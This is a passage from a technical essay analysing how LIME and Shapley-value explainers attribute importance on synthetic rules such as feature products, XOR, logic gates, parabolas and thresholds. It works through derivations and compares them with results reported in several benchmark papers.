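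A sum of squares behaves very differently. Let f = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄², again with ten features. The weight of each of the four is the average of its square inside the bin minus the average outside, which is 1.29 for an outer quartile and −1.29 for a middle one. The noise is about 0.08. The kernel width does not affect the weight, because the kernel factor for that feature has one value for all samples inside the bin and another for all samples outside it.

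| Rule, ten features | Weight of each true feature | Noise in the unused features | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two, both in the top quartile | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Product of two, both in middle quartiles | 0.003 | about 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Sum of four squares | 1.29 or −1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Curvature alone does no harm here, provided each feature acts on its own. R² for the squares is only 0.19 because a yes-or-no column captures little of how a square varies within the bins, but the right features still stand out by a wide margin in the explanation.

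Adding features makes the product harder to find. With a hundred features, the default kernel is so wide that the neighbourhood average of x₂ falls to 0.003 and the weight to 0.006, while the noise stays at about 0.036. Adding factors to the product also makes it harder to find. For x₁x₂x₃, with all three in the top quartile and ten features in total, each weight is 1.84 × 0.031², or about 0.002. The weights of the squares stay at 1.29 no matter how many unused features there are.

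The same formula accounts for the artefacts that Garreau and von Luxburg found with trees. Suppose a black box with two features outputs 1 inside a box that fills one bin of each feature, and 0 elsewhere. For an input in the box, each feature gets a weight of 0.34. For an input that shares the box's bin on the first feature but lies far away on the second, the output is 0 everywhere nearby, yet the first feature still gets 0.22. This happens because the neighbourhood is wide enough to reach the box, and the first feature's weight is the share of the neighbourhood that falls in the box's bin on the second feature. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this on a tree trained on a single bump, where two inputs far from the bump kept a high weight for the feature on which they were aligned with it. They expect the effect to fade with many features, because such alignments become rarer.

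The first bracket of the formula can also vanish. In one of their experiments, the black box was linear, with ten features spread uniformly between −10 and 10. Four bins per feature gave sensible weights, but with five, all the weights were close to 0 because the input sat in the central bin of each feature, where the averages inside and outside the bin are nearly equal.

### Tests on trained networks

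In 2018, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced an explainer called L2X, a neural network trained to pick out the most informative features for each input. They tested it against LIME, KernelSHAP and several gradient-based methods on four planted data sets. Each of the first three has ten standard normal features and gives the label 1 with a probability that depends on a formula:

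- a continuous version of XOR, the product X₁X₂
- "orange skin", the sum of the squares of four features minus 4
- a nonlinear additive rule, −100·sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + exp(−X₄)

In the fourth data set, a switch feature comes from one of two clusters centred at −3 and 3. Its cluster determines whether the label follows the orange-skin rule on one group of four features or the additive rule on another group.

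Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each data set and explained 10,000 validation inputs. For each input they recorded the median rank that each explainer gave to the true features. With ten features, the best possible score is 1.5 when two are true and 2.5 when four are true, and random ranking averages 5.5. On the orange skin data every method came close to the best score, and LIME and L2X were the most stable across inputs. On the product data, L2X, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT (a method that passes contributions backwards through the network) scored best, ahead of LIME. L2X beat all the others on the additive and switch data.

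The LIME results on the first two data sets match the calculation. The additive result is harder to interpret. The sine term ranges from −100 to 100 and the other three terms are mostly single digits, so the sign of the sine determines the label in all but a few per cent of rows. A network can be almost perfectly accurate without using X₃, so an explainer that ranks X₃ low may be describing the network correctly. Chen and colleagues inferred from the error rate that their networks had captured the important features, but a low error rate doesn't show that a network uses a term this weak.

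The figures quoted most often in later papers come from *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019), which proposes a rival explainer made of three networks. Its tests use 11 standard normal inputs and measure the share of true features that each method names. The same LIME figures appear in *Interpretable instance disease prediction based on causal feature selection and effect analysis* (Chen, Zhang and Qin, 2022), a medical paper that describes its own experiment with 20,000 training and 20,000 test rows. In that paper, LIME finds 13.8% of the true features on the product, 100% on the squares and 98.1% on the additive rule.

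The figures in the 2022 table are almost certainly not a second measurement. Peng, Fang and Li (2023) state in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* that they took all their baseline figures from INVASE, and their LIME row matches the 2022 table to the decimal. The row for the 2022 paper's own model also matches the INVASE row. The SHAP rows differ only on the additive rule, where the 2022 table has 65.2% of true features found and Peng and colleagues have 90.9%. Their figure for the next data set is 65.2%. That figure also can't be right for the additive rule, because the 2022 table gives a false discovery rate of 9.1% next to it, and the two rates add up to 100% when a method names exactly as many features as are true. The two tables therefore count as one experiment, from 2019.

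There is an independent rerun, though. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, repeated the tests 20 times with a slightly different additive formula and reported medians. Peng and colleagues also reproduce INVASE's results for a version with 89 further noise features. The percentages of true features found are:

| Rule | Chance, 11 inputs | LIME, 2019 | LIME, 2026 rerun | LIME, 100 inputs | SHAP, 2019 | SHAP, 100 inputs |
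|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two | 18 | 13.8 | 19 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 4.4 |
| Sum of four squares | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| Nonlinear additive | 36 | 98.1 | 96 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 88.8 |

The rerun scored 19% on the product, close to the 18% expected from guessing, which suggests that LIME does no better than chance. The 2019 figure is below 18%, but this may not mean that LIME avoids the right answer. All the explanations in such a test usually come from a single trained network, so 10,000 inputs don't amount to 10,000 independent trials. A network trained on noisy labels picks up small spurious slopes on many features, and LIME's wide neighbourhood preserves these while it shrinks the slopes of the product. LIME will then tend to name the same wrong features repeatedly, so the score for one network can easily be noticeably above or below 18%.

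With 100 inputs, the score for the product is 0, and the scores for the other two rules hardly change. This fits the calculation, in which the product's weight falls from 0.057 to 0.006 and the weights of the squares stay the same.

SHAP does better on the product when there are 11 inputs. If the background averages are 0, one factor alone contributes nothing and the two together contribute x₁x₂, so each gets half, which is 2 at (2, 2). The advantage almost disappears with 100 inputs, probably because SHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the feature subsets.

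*Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) reports a conflicting result, with LIME scoring 100 on the product and on the squares but 27.9 on the additive rule. The LIME settings could explain a disagreement this large on the product. With binning off, the multiplying features are clearly distinguishable from the noise at most inputs, but with the default quartile bins they aren't. A percentage for LIME on products therefore means little unless the binning setting is reported with it.

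### Switches

A switch is also an interaction, since it multiplies each branch of the rule by 1 or 0. In the sixth INVASE data set, the label depends on the squares of features 3 to 6 if feature 11 is negative, and on the additive rule for features 7 to 10 otherwise. LIME found 100% and 98% of the true features when the two rules were tested separately, but only 50.5% when they were combined. Ellinson and colleagues got 51% on the combined rule. Picking five of the eleven features at random would score 45%, so LIME seems at first to have learned almost nothing.

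The result is clearer in the version with 100 features, where LIME scored 50.1% and guessing would score 5%. LIME evidently finds the features of both branches reliably but doesn't distinguish which branch applies to the input. The multiplicative formula predicts this. The weight of a feature in one branch is its weight in the plain rule times the share of the neighbourhood in which that branch is active. For an input in the top quartile of the switch feature, with 11 features, that share is 0.51 for the branch that applies to the input and 0.49 for the other. LIME therefore picks its five features from both branches, and each one belongs to the right branch for about half the inputs.

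This could be worse for a user than the failure on the plain product. Half of the named features are irrelevant to this prediction, but the black box does use all of them in its general rule, so someone who knows that rule and checked the explanation would probably accept it.

### Three classes and twenty features

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran LIME on more complicated rules. Each data set has 5,000 rows, 20 standardised features and three classes. Each class has a score formula, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding a little random noise. In the linear task the scores are weighted sums of the first five features. In the sparse nonlinear task they are

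- sin(x₀) + x₁²
- x₂x₃ + x₄
- cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃²

and in the interaction task they are

- x₀x₁ + x₂
- x₃x₄ + x₅
- x₀x₃ + x₁x₄

Katakam trained one network per data set, repeated everything with four random seeds, and scored explanations only where the network's prediction was correct. The paper proposes an explainer of its own, AGOP-IxG, which multiplies the network's gradient by a matrix that summarises the gradients over the training data. This explainer had the best rank correlation on all three tasks (0.707, 0.516 and 0.534). The results for the established methods were:

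| Task | LIME, rank correlation | SHAP, rank correlation | LIME, share of weight on noise features | Gradient times input, same share | Same share if all weights were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.299 | 0.75 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.358 | 0.511 | 0.619 | 0.461 | 0.75 |
| Interaction | 0.230 | 0.466 | 0.629 | 0.536 | 0.70 |

On the linear task, 0.696 is close to the maximum of 0.76, which is set by the ties among the fifteen noise features. On the interaction task, LIME put 63% of its weight on the 14 noise features, while an explainer that weighted every feature equally would put 70% there. LIME also correctly named only 37% of the top six features, compared with 30% for guessing.

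The rules in the interaction task are the mixed kind, in which the additive term tends to hide the product. With 20 features and binning off, the default kernel multiplies the slopes of x₀ and x₁ by 0.08 and leaves the slope of x₂ unchanged. The third class has no additive term, so a surrogate fitted over a wide neighbourhood has nothing to detect in its score. Scores broken down by class would have been a good test of this, but Katakam doesn't report them.

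The networks' extreme confidence could also have lowered LIME's scores. Their average top probability was 0.98 to 0.99 on all three tasks. LIME fits its surrogate to that probability, which is then almost flat around the input and changes abruptly at a class boundary, close to a step function. This saturation alone can't have caused the drop, because LIME did well on the linear network, which was just as confident. Saturation may still make a product of features harder to find, but the experiment has no unsaturated network to compare with.

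The ground truth is also a problem. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam multiplies the slope of the planted score at the exact input by the input's value. This favours gradient-based methods over LIME, whose weights are neighbourhood averages. In the linear task, the ground truth also counts only the winning class's formula. But the probability of class 0 falls when the score of class 1 rises, so a feature that appears only in the formula for class 1 still affects the prediction. If the interaction task uses the same convention, an explanation that correctly mentions x₅ for a class-0 prediction scores lower for doing so.

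The share of weight on noise features depends on the network but not on the choice between slopes and averages, since the planted rule ignores those features under any definition. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so they had memorised some of that noise, which the noise features make easy. Plain gradients, which measure the network directly, put 54% of their weight on noise features in the interaction task, so part of LIME's 63% is probably a correct description of an overfitted network. Another part is sampling noise, because Katakam used 1,000 samples per explanation, which makes the random error about 2.2 times as large as with the default 5,000.

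Even so, LIME's rank correlation fell much more from the linear task to the interaction task than the other methods' did. On the same networks and against the same ground truth, it fell from 0.696 to 0.230, while SHAP's fell from 0.642 to 0.466 and the plain gradient's from 0.521 to 0.431. The memorised noise and the one-class ground truth affect all three methods, so they can't account for most of that difference. The most likely cause is the averaging in the surrogate, though the small sample and the saturated probabilities may also contribute.

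## XOR, AND and other logical rules

Boolean rules, which take yes-or-no inputs, are convenient for testing because the tester can list every possible input. XOR on two features has only four inputs, few enough to fit LIME's surrogate by hand. It is the yes-or-no version of the product of two features that Chen and colleagues used to test L2X.

### XOR on four samples

Let the explained input be (1, 0), for which XOR gives 1, and suppose each feature is on in half of the training data. Let a be the factor by which changing one feature lowers a sample's weight. The four possible samples, with a 1 for each feature that keeps its original value, are:

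| Sample | x₁ unchanged | x₂ unchanged | Output | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | a |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | a² |

We first ignore the kernel and weight the four samples equally. The average output is ½ whether or not x₁ has changed, so x₁ gets a weight of exactly 0, as does x₂ by the same reasoning. The surrogate is the constant ½, and its R² is exactly 0. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that features the black box ignores also get a weight of 0, so this explanation is identical to one for a black box that uses neither feature.

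With the kernel, the average output is 1/(1 + a) when x₁ is unchanged and a/(1 + a) when it has changed. The weight of x₁ is the difference:

w = (1 − a)/(1 + a)

By symmetry, x₂ gets the same weight. If the explained input is (0, 0) or (1, 1), where the output is 0, both weights keep this size but are negative. The fit then has R² = 2w²/(1 + w²).

All of LIME's signal on XOR therefore comes from the distance weighting, which the default width makes very weak. With d features, a is exp(−0.89/d). For a black box with only the two XOR features, a is 0.64, so each weight is 0.22 and R² is 0.09. With 12 features, ten of them unused, a is 0.93, each XOR feature's weight is 0.037 and R² is 0.003. With 5,000 samples, sampling noise gives each unused feature a weight of about ±0.014. The XOR weights are larger than that, but an unused feature still often outranks at least one of them. The two XOR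 features take the top two places in a little over half of explanations, compared with 1.5% for guessing. If XOR runs over three features, so that the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on, each weight shrinks to the square of its value for two-feature XOR. With 12 features that is 0.0014, a tenth of the noise.

Narrowing the kernel helps LIME detect XOR, but only up to a point. With 12 features, lowering the width from the default 2.6 to 1 raises the XOR weights to 0.24 and the noise to only about 0.02, so LIME finds both features almost every time. At a width of 0.5, the formula gives weights of 0.76. But a sample with half its features changed then has a weight of about 0.000006, and the 5,000 samples carry about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. That is too few to estimate 12 weights, and the ridge penalty, negligible at the default width, would shrink the XOR weights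 by more than half. A user who doesn't know the rule has no obvious way to choose a width that works.

### AND and OR

AND and OR are also interactions, but LIME handles them much better than XOR. An AND of k features outputs 1 only when all k are on. When one of these features is on, the output is 1 in 1/2^(k−1) of samples, and when it is off, the output is always 0. If all samples are weighted equally, LIME therefore gives each of the k features a weight of 1/2^(k−1) and every unused feature a weight of 0. OR is an AND with on and off swapped, so its weights have the same size.

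R² follows from two variances. The output is 1 in a share 2^(−k) of samples, so its variance is 2^(−k)(1 − 2^(−k)). Each true feature explains a quarter of its squared weight, which is 4^(−k), and the features are independent, so the surrogate explains k·4^(−k) in total. The ratio is

R² = k/(2^k − 1)

| True features k | Weight of each | Noise in unused features, 5,000 samples | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
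| 2 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

For an AND of k = 5 features, the surrogate leaves 84% of the variance unexplained, but each true feature's weight is about 14 times the noise. The poor fidelity score is therefore misleading, because the explanation still names the right features. It starts to fail only for long rules. At k = 8, all eight features are on in just 20 of the 5,000 samples, so the fit depends on those 20.

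LIME identifies the right features, but the sizes of their weights can mislead. For x₁ AND x₂ at the input (1, 0), the output is 0. Turning x₂ on would change the output, whereas turning x₁ off would not. If all samples are weighted equally, LIME gives x₁ a weight of +0.5 and x₂ a weight of −0.5. In a model with 12 features, the default kernel changes these only to +0.48 and −0.52. The signs are sensible, because x₁ pushes towards 1 and x₂ against it. But the similar sizes suggest that the two features are equally important, even though x₁ made no difference to this prediction. LIME has described the general rule, as it did with the switches in the INVASE tests.

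### XOR under Shapley values

On XOR, exact Shapley values can be much better than LIME's weights or no better, depending on what replaces an absent feature. Suppose each absent feature is randomly set on or off with equal chance. The average output of XOR is ½ when neither of its features is known, and still ½ when one is known, because the other is random. When both are known, it is the actual output. The feature added second therefore gets the whole change, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of it. Unused features get 0, however many there are.

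If absent features take the value 0, a common default, then at (1, 1) the first feature to join raises the XOR output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature's contribution is ½·(+1) + ½·(−1) = 0.

| Input | Output | Credit with a random background | Credit with an all-zero reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 |
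| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0 and 0 |

With the all-zero reference, Shapley values never credit both XOR features at the same input, although flipping either feature changes the output at all four inputs. The reference matters because Shapley values always add up to the difference between the black box's output at the input and its output at the reference, so they sum to zero when the two outputs are equal. A feature whose value equals its reference value always gets 0, since replacing it changes nothing.

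Coding the inputs as −1 and 1 doesn't settle which reference to use. Lee and colleagues point out that 0 isn't a valid input to a Boolean model coded this way, so a reference of 0 tests the network on a value its rule doesn't cover. For AND and OR, their reference is whichever of the all-true and all-false inputs gives the opposite output. They give no ground truth for general Boolean formulas because a reference is so hard to define.

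Sarpong and Commey note that different kernels yield different attributions. On XOR with 12 features, the Shapley kernel with a random background gives each of the two XOR features 0.25, while LIME's default gives each 0.037. KernelSHAP's value is larger because its surrogate must match the model's output exactly at the explained input, and only the two XOR features can account for the gap between that output and the average.

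Even exact Shapley values with a random background can mislead on other Boolean rules. Researchers who study explanations through formal logic call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that fixes the output, much like the sets that Afchar and colleagues use. Suppose the output equals x₂ when a switch s is on and x₁ when s is off. When s and x₂ are on and x₁ is off, the output is 1, and s and x₂ alone fix it, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley value of x₁ is −0.125, against 0.375 for x₂ and 0.25 for s, because adding x₁ before s changes the expected output.

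Shapley values can also give credit to irrelevant features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every even number of inputs from four up, some Boolean function has an input at which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one gets exactly 0. In an example from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), three relevant features get about 0.12 each and an irrelevant one gets more. That paper concludes that Shapley values will almost surely mislead people in some uses.

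A defender can argue, as with LIME's average effects, that Shapley values were never meant to measure logical relevance, and x₁ does affect the average they measure. More samples can't remove the mismatch, because KernelSHAP converges to the same Shapley values.

### What counts as relevant in "True OR True"

Researchers who test explanations on Boolean rules disagree about which features count as relevant, even for a single gate. Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*, adapted an existing definition of influence in Boolean functions. They count a feature as relevant if changing it alone would change the gate's value. In True AND False, only the False is relevant.

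Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, object to what this implies for True OR True. Changing either input alone leaves the result true, so neither is decisive, yet they argue that both matter. They replace the yes-or-no definition with a degree of responsibility, taken from the theory of actual causation. An input's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before the output depends on this one. In True OR True, k is 1 for each input, so each has a responsibility of ½.

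Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, take a third view, that one true input is enough to explain a true OR, so an explanation may include either true input. Lee and colleagues' ground truth splits the credit equally among the true inputs.

| Definition | True OR True | False OR False | True AND False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive on its own (Tritscher and colleagues) | neither | both | the False |
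| Degree of responsibility (Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues) | ½ each | 1 each | 1 for the False, 0 for the True |
| Smallest sufficient set (Schwenke and Atzmueller) | either one | both | the False |
| Equal split (Lee and colleagues) | half each | half each | all to the False |

The definitions agree on the last two columns, so they differ only in how they treat redundancy. LIME can't match any of them on OR, because with equal sample weights it gives the two inputs weights of the same size at every input pair. Under every definition that covers XOR, both inputs count at every input pair. XOR is therefore a cleaner test than AND or OR, since a poor score can't be due to the choice of definition.

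### Networks trained on truth tables

Tritscher and colleagues tested explainers on a network that had learned the whole truth table, so wrong explanations could not be blamed on the network's errors on unseen inputs. According to *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, from the University of Würzburg's Data Science Chair, each data set has 12 Boolean features and contains all 4,096 possible inputs once. In the XOR set, the label is the XOR of the first two features, and every row lists its relevant features. An explainer's score is the share of inputs for which its top features exactly match the relevant ones.

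*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tested eight explanation methods and reports in its summary that many failed on plain XOR. Most methods did better on rules built only from AND and OR, but scores fell steadily as those rules grew. For LIME on the XOR set with 12 features, the calculation predicts an exact match a little over half the time at 5,000 samples, and the match rate would drop quickly with fewer samples.

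Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with explainers from the Captum library at their default settings. They did not run LIME, but they ran two methods that estimate Shapley values. One was KernelSHAP, and the other, Shapley sampling, adds the features one at a time in random orders and averages the changes in output. The shares of inputs with an exact match were:

| Rule | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | Guessing |
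|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.88 | 0.068 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| OR | 0.878 | 0.054 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| XOR | 0.692 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

The guessing column assumes a random ranking of the 12 inputs. It gives a range for AND and OR, depending on whether the redundant cases count. KernelSHAP is barely better than guessing on both XOR and AND. A linear surrogate can identify the features in AND, so the XOR result is not strong evidence that a linear surrogate can't handle XOR.

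The two methods estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them comes from the estimation. By default, Captum's KernelSHAP queries the model 25 times per explanation, which is very few for fitting 12 weights, while its Shapley sampler uses 25 random orders of the 12 inputs, or about 300 queries. Most likely, KernelSHAP's explanations were mostly noise on every rule, and its XOR score is almost no evidence about XOR. Shapley sampling gives better evidence because it works on AND but drops from 0.88 to 0.69 on XOR.

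The score of 0.69 also depends on the reference. If absent inputs had been set to False, exact Shapley values would never have credited both XOR features, and the score would have been near 0. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues instead use a three-valued logic in which a variable can also be unassigned, and XOR with one unassigned input is itself unassigned. An unassigned reference therefore behaves much like a random background, which is probably why the sampler could succeed.

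### Random formulas

A handful of hand-written rules may happen to favour some explainers, so Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also generated random formulas, ten for each size from three to ten variables. One family used only AND and OR, and the other also allowed NOT and XOR. They trained a 12-input network on each formula to 100% accuracy and ran every explainer on the full set of assignments.

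The ground truth was each input's degree of responsibility. For formulas in which each variable appears only once, a two-pass algorithm computed it. The first pass found the smallest number of inputs that must change to flip each gate, and the second distributed responsibility from the top of the formula down. For other formulas, it was computed by enumerating the whole truth table.

They scored explanations by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two ways of dividing a total among the inputs. It is 0 when the two are identical, so lower scores are better.

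| Variables | KernelSHAP, AND and OR only | KernelSHAP, XOR and NOT allowed | Shapley sampling, AND and OR only | Shapley sampling, XOR and NOT allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.230 | 0.124 | 0.192 |
| 8 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 0.190 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.206 | 0.303 | 0.175 | 0.269 |

As formulas grow, KernelSHAP's divergence rises from 0.160 to 0.303 when XOR and NOT are allowed. Without them, it starts at 0.127, peaks at 0.213 at eight variables and ends at 0.206. Allowing XOR and NOT therefore adds 0.03 for the smallest formulas and about 0.10 for the largest. Shapley sampling is the better estimator at every size, but its divergence increases by similar amounts (0.05 and 0.09), so the effect doesn't depend on KernelSHAP's small sample. The design doesn't separate XOR's effect from NOT's, because the formulas that allow one also allow the other.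 Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues point to XOR, because a True on one side of it can raise or lower the output depending on the other side, which makes Shapley estimates very sensitive to which samples the method draws.

Both Shapley methods diverge more as the formulas grow, which is worse than it looks because an uninformative explanation would diverge less. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, an explanation that spread its credit evenly over all 12 inputs would score 0.38 when three variables are equally responsible but only 0.06 when ten are.

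Methods that use the network's internals did better. Integrated gradients, which adds up the network's slopes along a path from a reference to the input, scored 0.105 on ten-variable formulas with XOR and NOT. B-ReX, the explainer that the paper proposes, scored best, at 0.072. It sets blocks of inputs to unassigned, records how many other blocks must also be unassigned before the output depends on a given block, and repeats this inside the blocks that matter. This approximates the degree of responsibility directly, so its lead on a test that scores responsibility comes partly from its design. B-ReX also led on the plain AND, OR and XOR rules under the older definition of relevance, with exact matches on at least 98.6% of inputs. Its design gives it less of an advantage there.

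### Other evidence on logic gates

Lee and colleagues tested ten-input AND and OR gates using the same library. On their hand-built AND network, the mean squared error was 0.355 for KernelSHAP, 0.064 for LIME and 0.010 for Shapley sampling. The OR figures were nearly identical. Their ground truth divides a change of 2 in the output equally among the m inputs that keep the AND false, so each gets 2/m. An all-zero explanation would have an error of about 0.09, averaged over all 1,024 inputs. LIME's error is only modestly lower than that, and KernelSHAP's is almost four times as high.

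The weight formula for AND accounts for some of LIME's error. With five false inputs, the ground truth gives each a weight of 0.4. If the explainer replaces absent inputs with True, the output changes only when all five are absent, so the surrogate's weights are about 0.125. LIME then identifies the right features but gives their weights the wrong scale. This doesn't explain KernelSHAP's error, because exact Shapley values match this ground truth and Shapley sampling comes close to it.

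Schwenke and Atzmueller ran a much larger test, with 21 data sets built from AND, OR and XOR gates. They compared 14 methods, including KernelSHAP but not LIME, on two kinds of network, and based their main results on networks that reached 100% accuracy. Each data set contained inputs that had no effect on the label. An explainer missed something the prediction needed if it scored a necessary input below the highest-scoring of these. KernelSHAP did this for 45% of inputs, averaged over the two classes, and integrated gradients, the best method, did it for 26%. No method was reliable in any scenario, and all performed poorly where XOR was present.

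KernelSHAP's ranks are another reason not to attribute every poor result to XOR. Across all of the paper's measures, it came second of 14 on data sets that mixed AND and OR gates, tenth on data sets with only XOR gates, and twelfth on data sets with only OR gates. A method that ranks lower on OR than on XOR probably has a problem other than interactions that cancel. This was also Captum's implementation.

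Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute the XOR failures to explanations that give one number per input, and argue for scoring pairs of inputs. For the surrogate at the start, let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when the corresponding feature is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The output around (1, 0) is exactly 1 − z₁ − z₂ + 2z₁z₂, so adding a column for z₁z₂ raises R² from 0 to 1. With 12 features, covering every pair takes 66 extra columns, and a three-way XOR would need triples as well.

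They also doubt that XOR matters much in practice. An object in a photograph is a combination of parts (AND) that can take many forms (OR), and one part seldom cancels another. Interactions in tabular data often look similar. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose normal temperature lowers the predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. The rule is "normal temperature AND NOT drug", and LIME would name both features. This makes XOR a worst case, but the argument rests on examples, and nobody in these studies counted how often trained models contain XOR-like rules.

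## Curved boundaries, peaks and thresholds

A linear surrogate can also go wrong when the black box uses only one feature, if the output curves, peaks or jumps as that feature changes. The size of the error depends on how much of the curve the weighted neighbourhood covers, so the same black box can look almost perfectly linear at one kernel width and not linear at all at another.

### A parabola at five kernel widths

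Take f(z) = z² with binning off and a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted neighbourhood is a normal curve with centre m and variance τ². Writing z = m + u, where u is the deviation from the centre, gives

z² = m² + 2mu + u²

The first two terms form a straight line, whose slope is the surrogate weight of 2m found earlier. The last term has no correlation with u, so the fit leaves its variation in the error. The linear term has variance 4m²τ² and u² has variance 2τ⁴, so

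R² = 4m²τ² / (4m²τ² + 2τ⁴) = 2m² / (2m² + τ²)

For an input at 1, where the true slope is 2, the results are:

| Kernel width | Centre m | Spread τ | Surrogate weight | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 2.37 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The last three widths are LIME's defaults for one, four and ten features. Adding nine features that the black box ignores therefore cuts the weight of the one it uses from 1.28 to 0.30.

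Most of this loss occurs because the neighbourhood shifts towards the data mean. With the package option that centres the samples on the explained input, the weight is exactly 2 at every width, and R² at a width of 2.37 is 0.70 instead of 0.05.

The same steps work for any quadratic. If its slope at the centre of the neighbourhood is g and its second derivative is c, then

R² = 1 / (1 + ½(cτ/g)²)

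The slope changes by cτ over one standard deviation of the neighbourhood. R² is 0.89 if this change is half the slope and 0.33 if it is twice the slope. The fit therefore depends on the slope and the size of the neighbourhood as well as the curvature. A linear surrogate fits a sharply curved function well in a small enough neighbourhood, but fits even a gently curved one badly where the slope is close to 0.

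For other smooth functions, the weight is the average slope over the neighbourhood, which can differ from the slope at the centre. For example, z³ has a slope of 3 at an input of 1. Even when the neighbourhood is centred exactly there, a spread of 0.92 gives a weight of about 5.5, because the steep part of the curve raises the average.

### Bottoms and peaks

At the bottom of the parabola, where x = 0, the surrogate weight and R² are both 0, as in the earlier three-sample example. They stay at 0 for every kernel width because m is always 0. If the black box is z₁² + 0.1z₂ and the input is (0, 0), the explanation gives z₁ a weight of 0 and z₂ a weight of 0.1. A user would conclude that only z₂ matters, although z₁ accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the output over the data.

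LIME's default bins avoid this failure, because a squared feature in a middle quartile gets a weight of −1.29. LIME's perfect score on the orange-skin data probably depended on binning, because with raw values a feature near 0 would often have ranked below the noise.

At a peak, a surrogate can give a feature's effect the wrong sign. Suppose the output is a bell-shaped bump of height 1 and standard deviation 0.5, centred at 1, and the explained input is at the peak. Moving the feature in either direction lowers the output. With ten features and the default kernel, the neighbourhood is centred at 0.15, on the left slope of the bump, so the surrogate weight is +0.27. A user would reasonably expect increasing the feature to raise the output, but the increase would lower it. The weight is defensible only as a comparison with the average input, for which the output is lower.

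A kernel width of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.04, much closer to the true slope of 0. But R² is 0.02 for this fit and 0.46 for the misleading fit with the wide kernel, since a flat line explains none of the variation around a peak. Choosing the kernel width by R² would therefore favor the wide kernel.

### Thresholds

A hard threshold behaves differently from a curve because it doesn't straighten out under magnification. Let the black box output 1 if z is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and let t be the distance from the neighbourhood's centre to the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the neighbourhood. The covariance between z and the output is then τφ(t), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Dividing by τ² gives the weight:

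weight = φ(t)/τ

The output is 0 in a share Φ(t) of the neighbourhood, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so its variance is Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)). The surrogate explains φ(t)² of this, which gives

R² = φ(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)))

The R² of a linear surrogate fitted to a threshold rule is 0.64 when the threshold runs through the centre of the neighbourhood, 0.44 when it is one standard deviation away and 0.13 when it is two away. R² can't exceed 0.64 at any kernel width, although the surrogate's weight always has the right sign, such as positive for a rule that switches on as z rises. The same holds for a threshold on a weighted sum of several features. If the neighbourhood has the same spread in every feature, the surrogate weights are proportional to the coefficients of the sum.

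The sizes of the weights are much less reliable. For a threshold at 1 and an input at 2, they are:

| Kernel width | Surrogate weight | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | no variation to explain |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2.37 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

At a width of 0.1 the threshold is almost ten standard deviations away, so every sample close enough to affect the fit lies on the same side of it and the surrogate is flat. At the same width, the surrogate's weight is 4.0 for an input exactly on the threshold. The output jumps by 1 in both cases, so the weight mainly measures how close the input is to the threshold. A wide kernel works better here because the surrogate responds to the threshold from further away, whereas a narrow kernel worked better for the parabola. Decision trees and random forests consist entirely of thresholds, so a kernel width that suits a smooth neural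 network may be useless on a forest trained on the same data.

### A circular boundary

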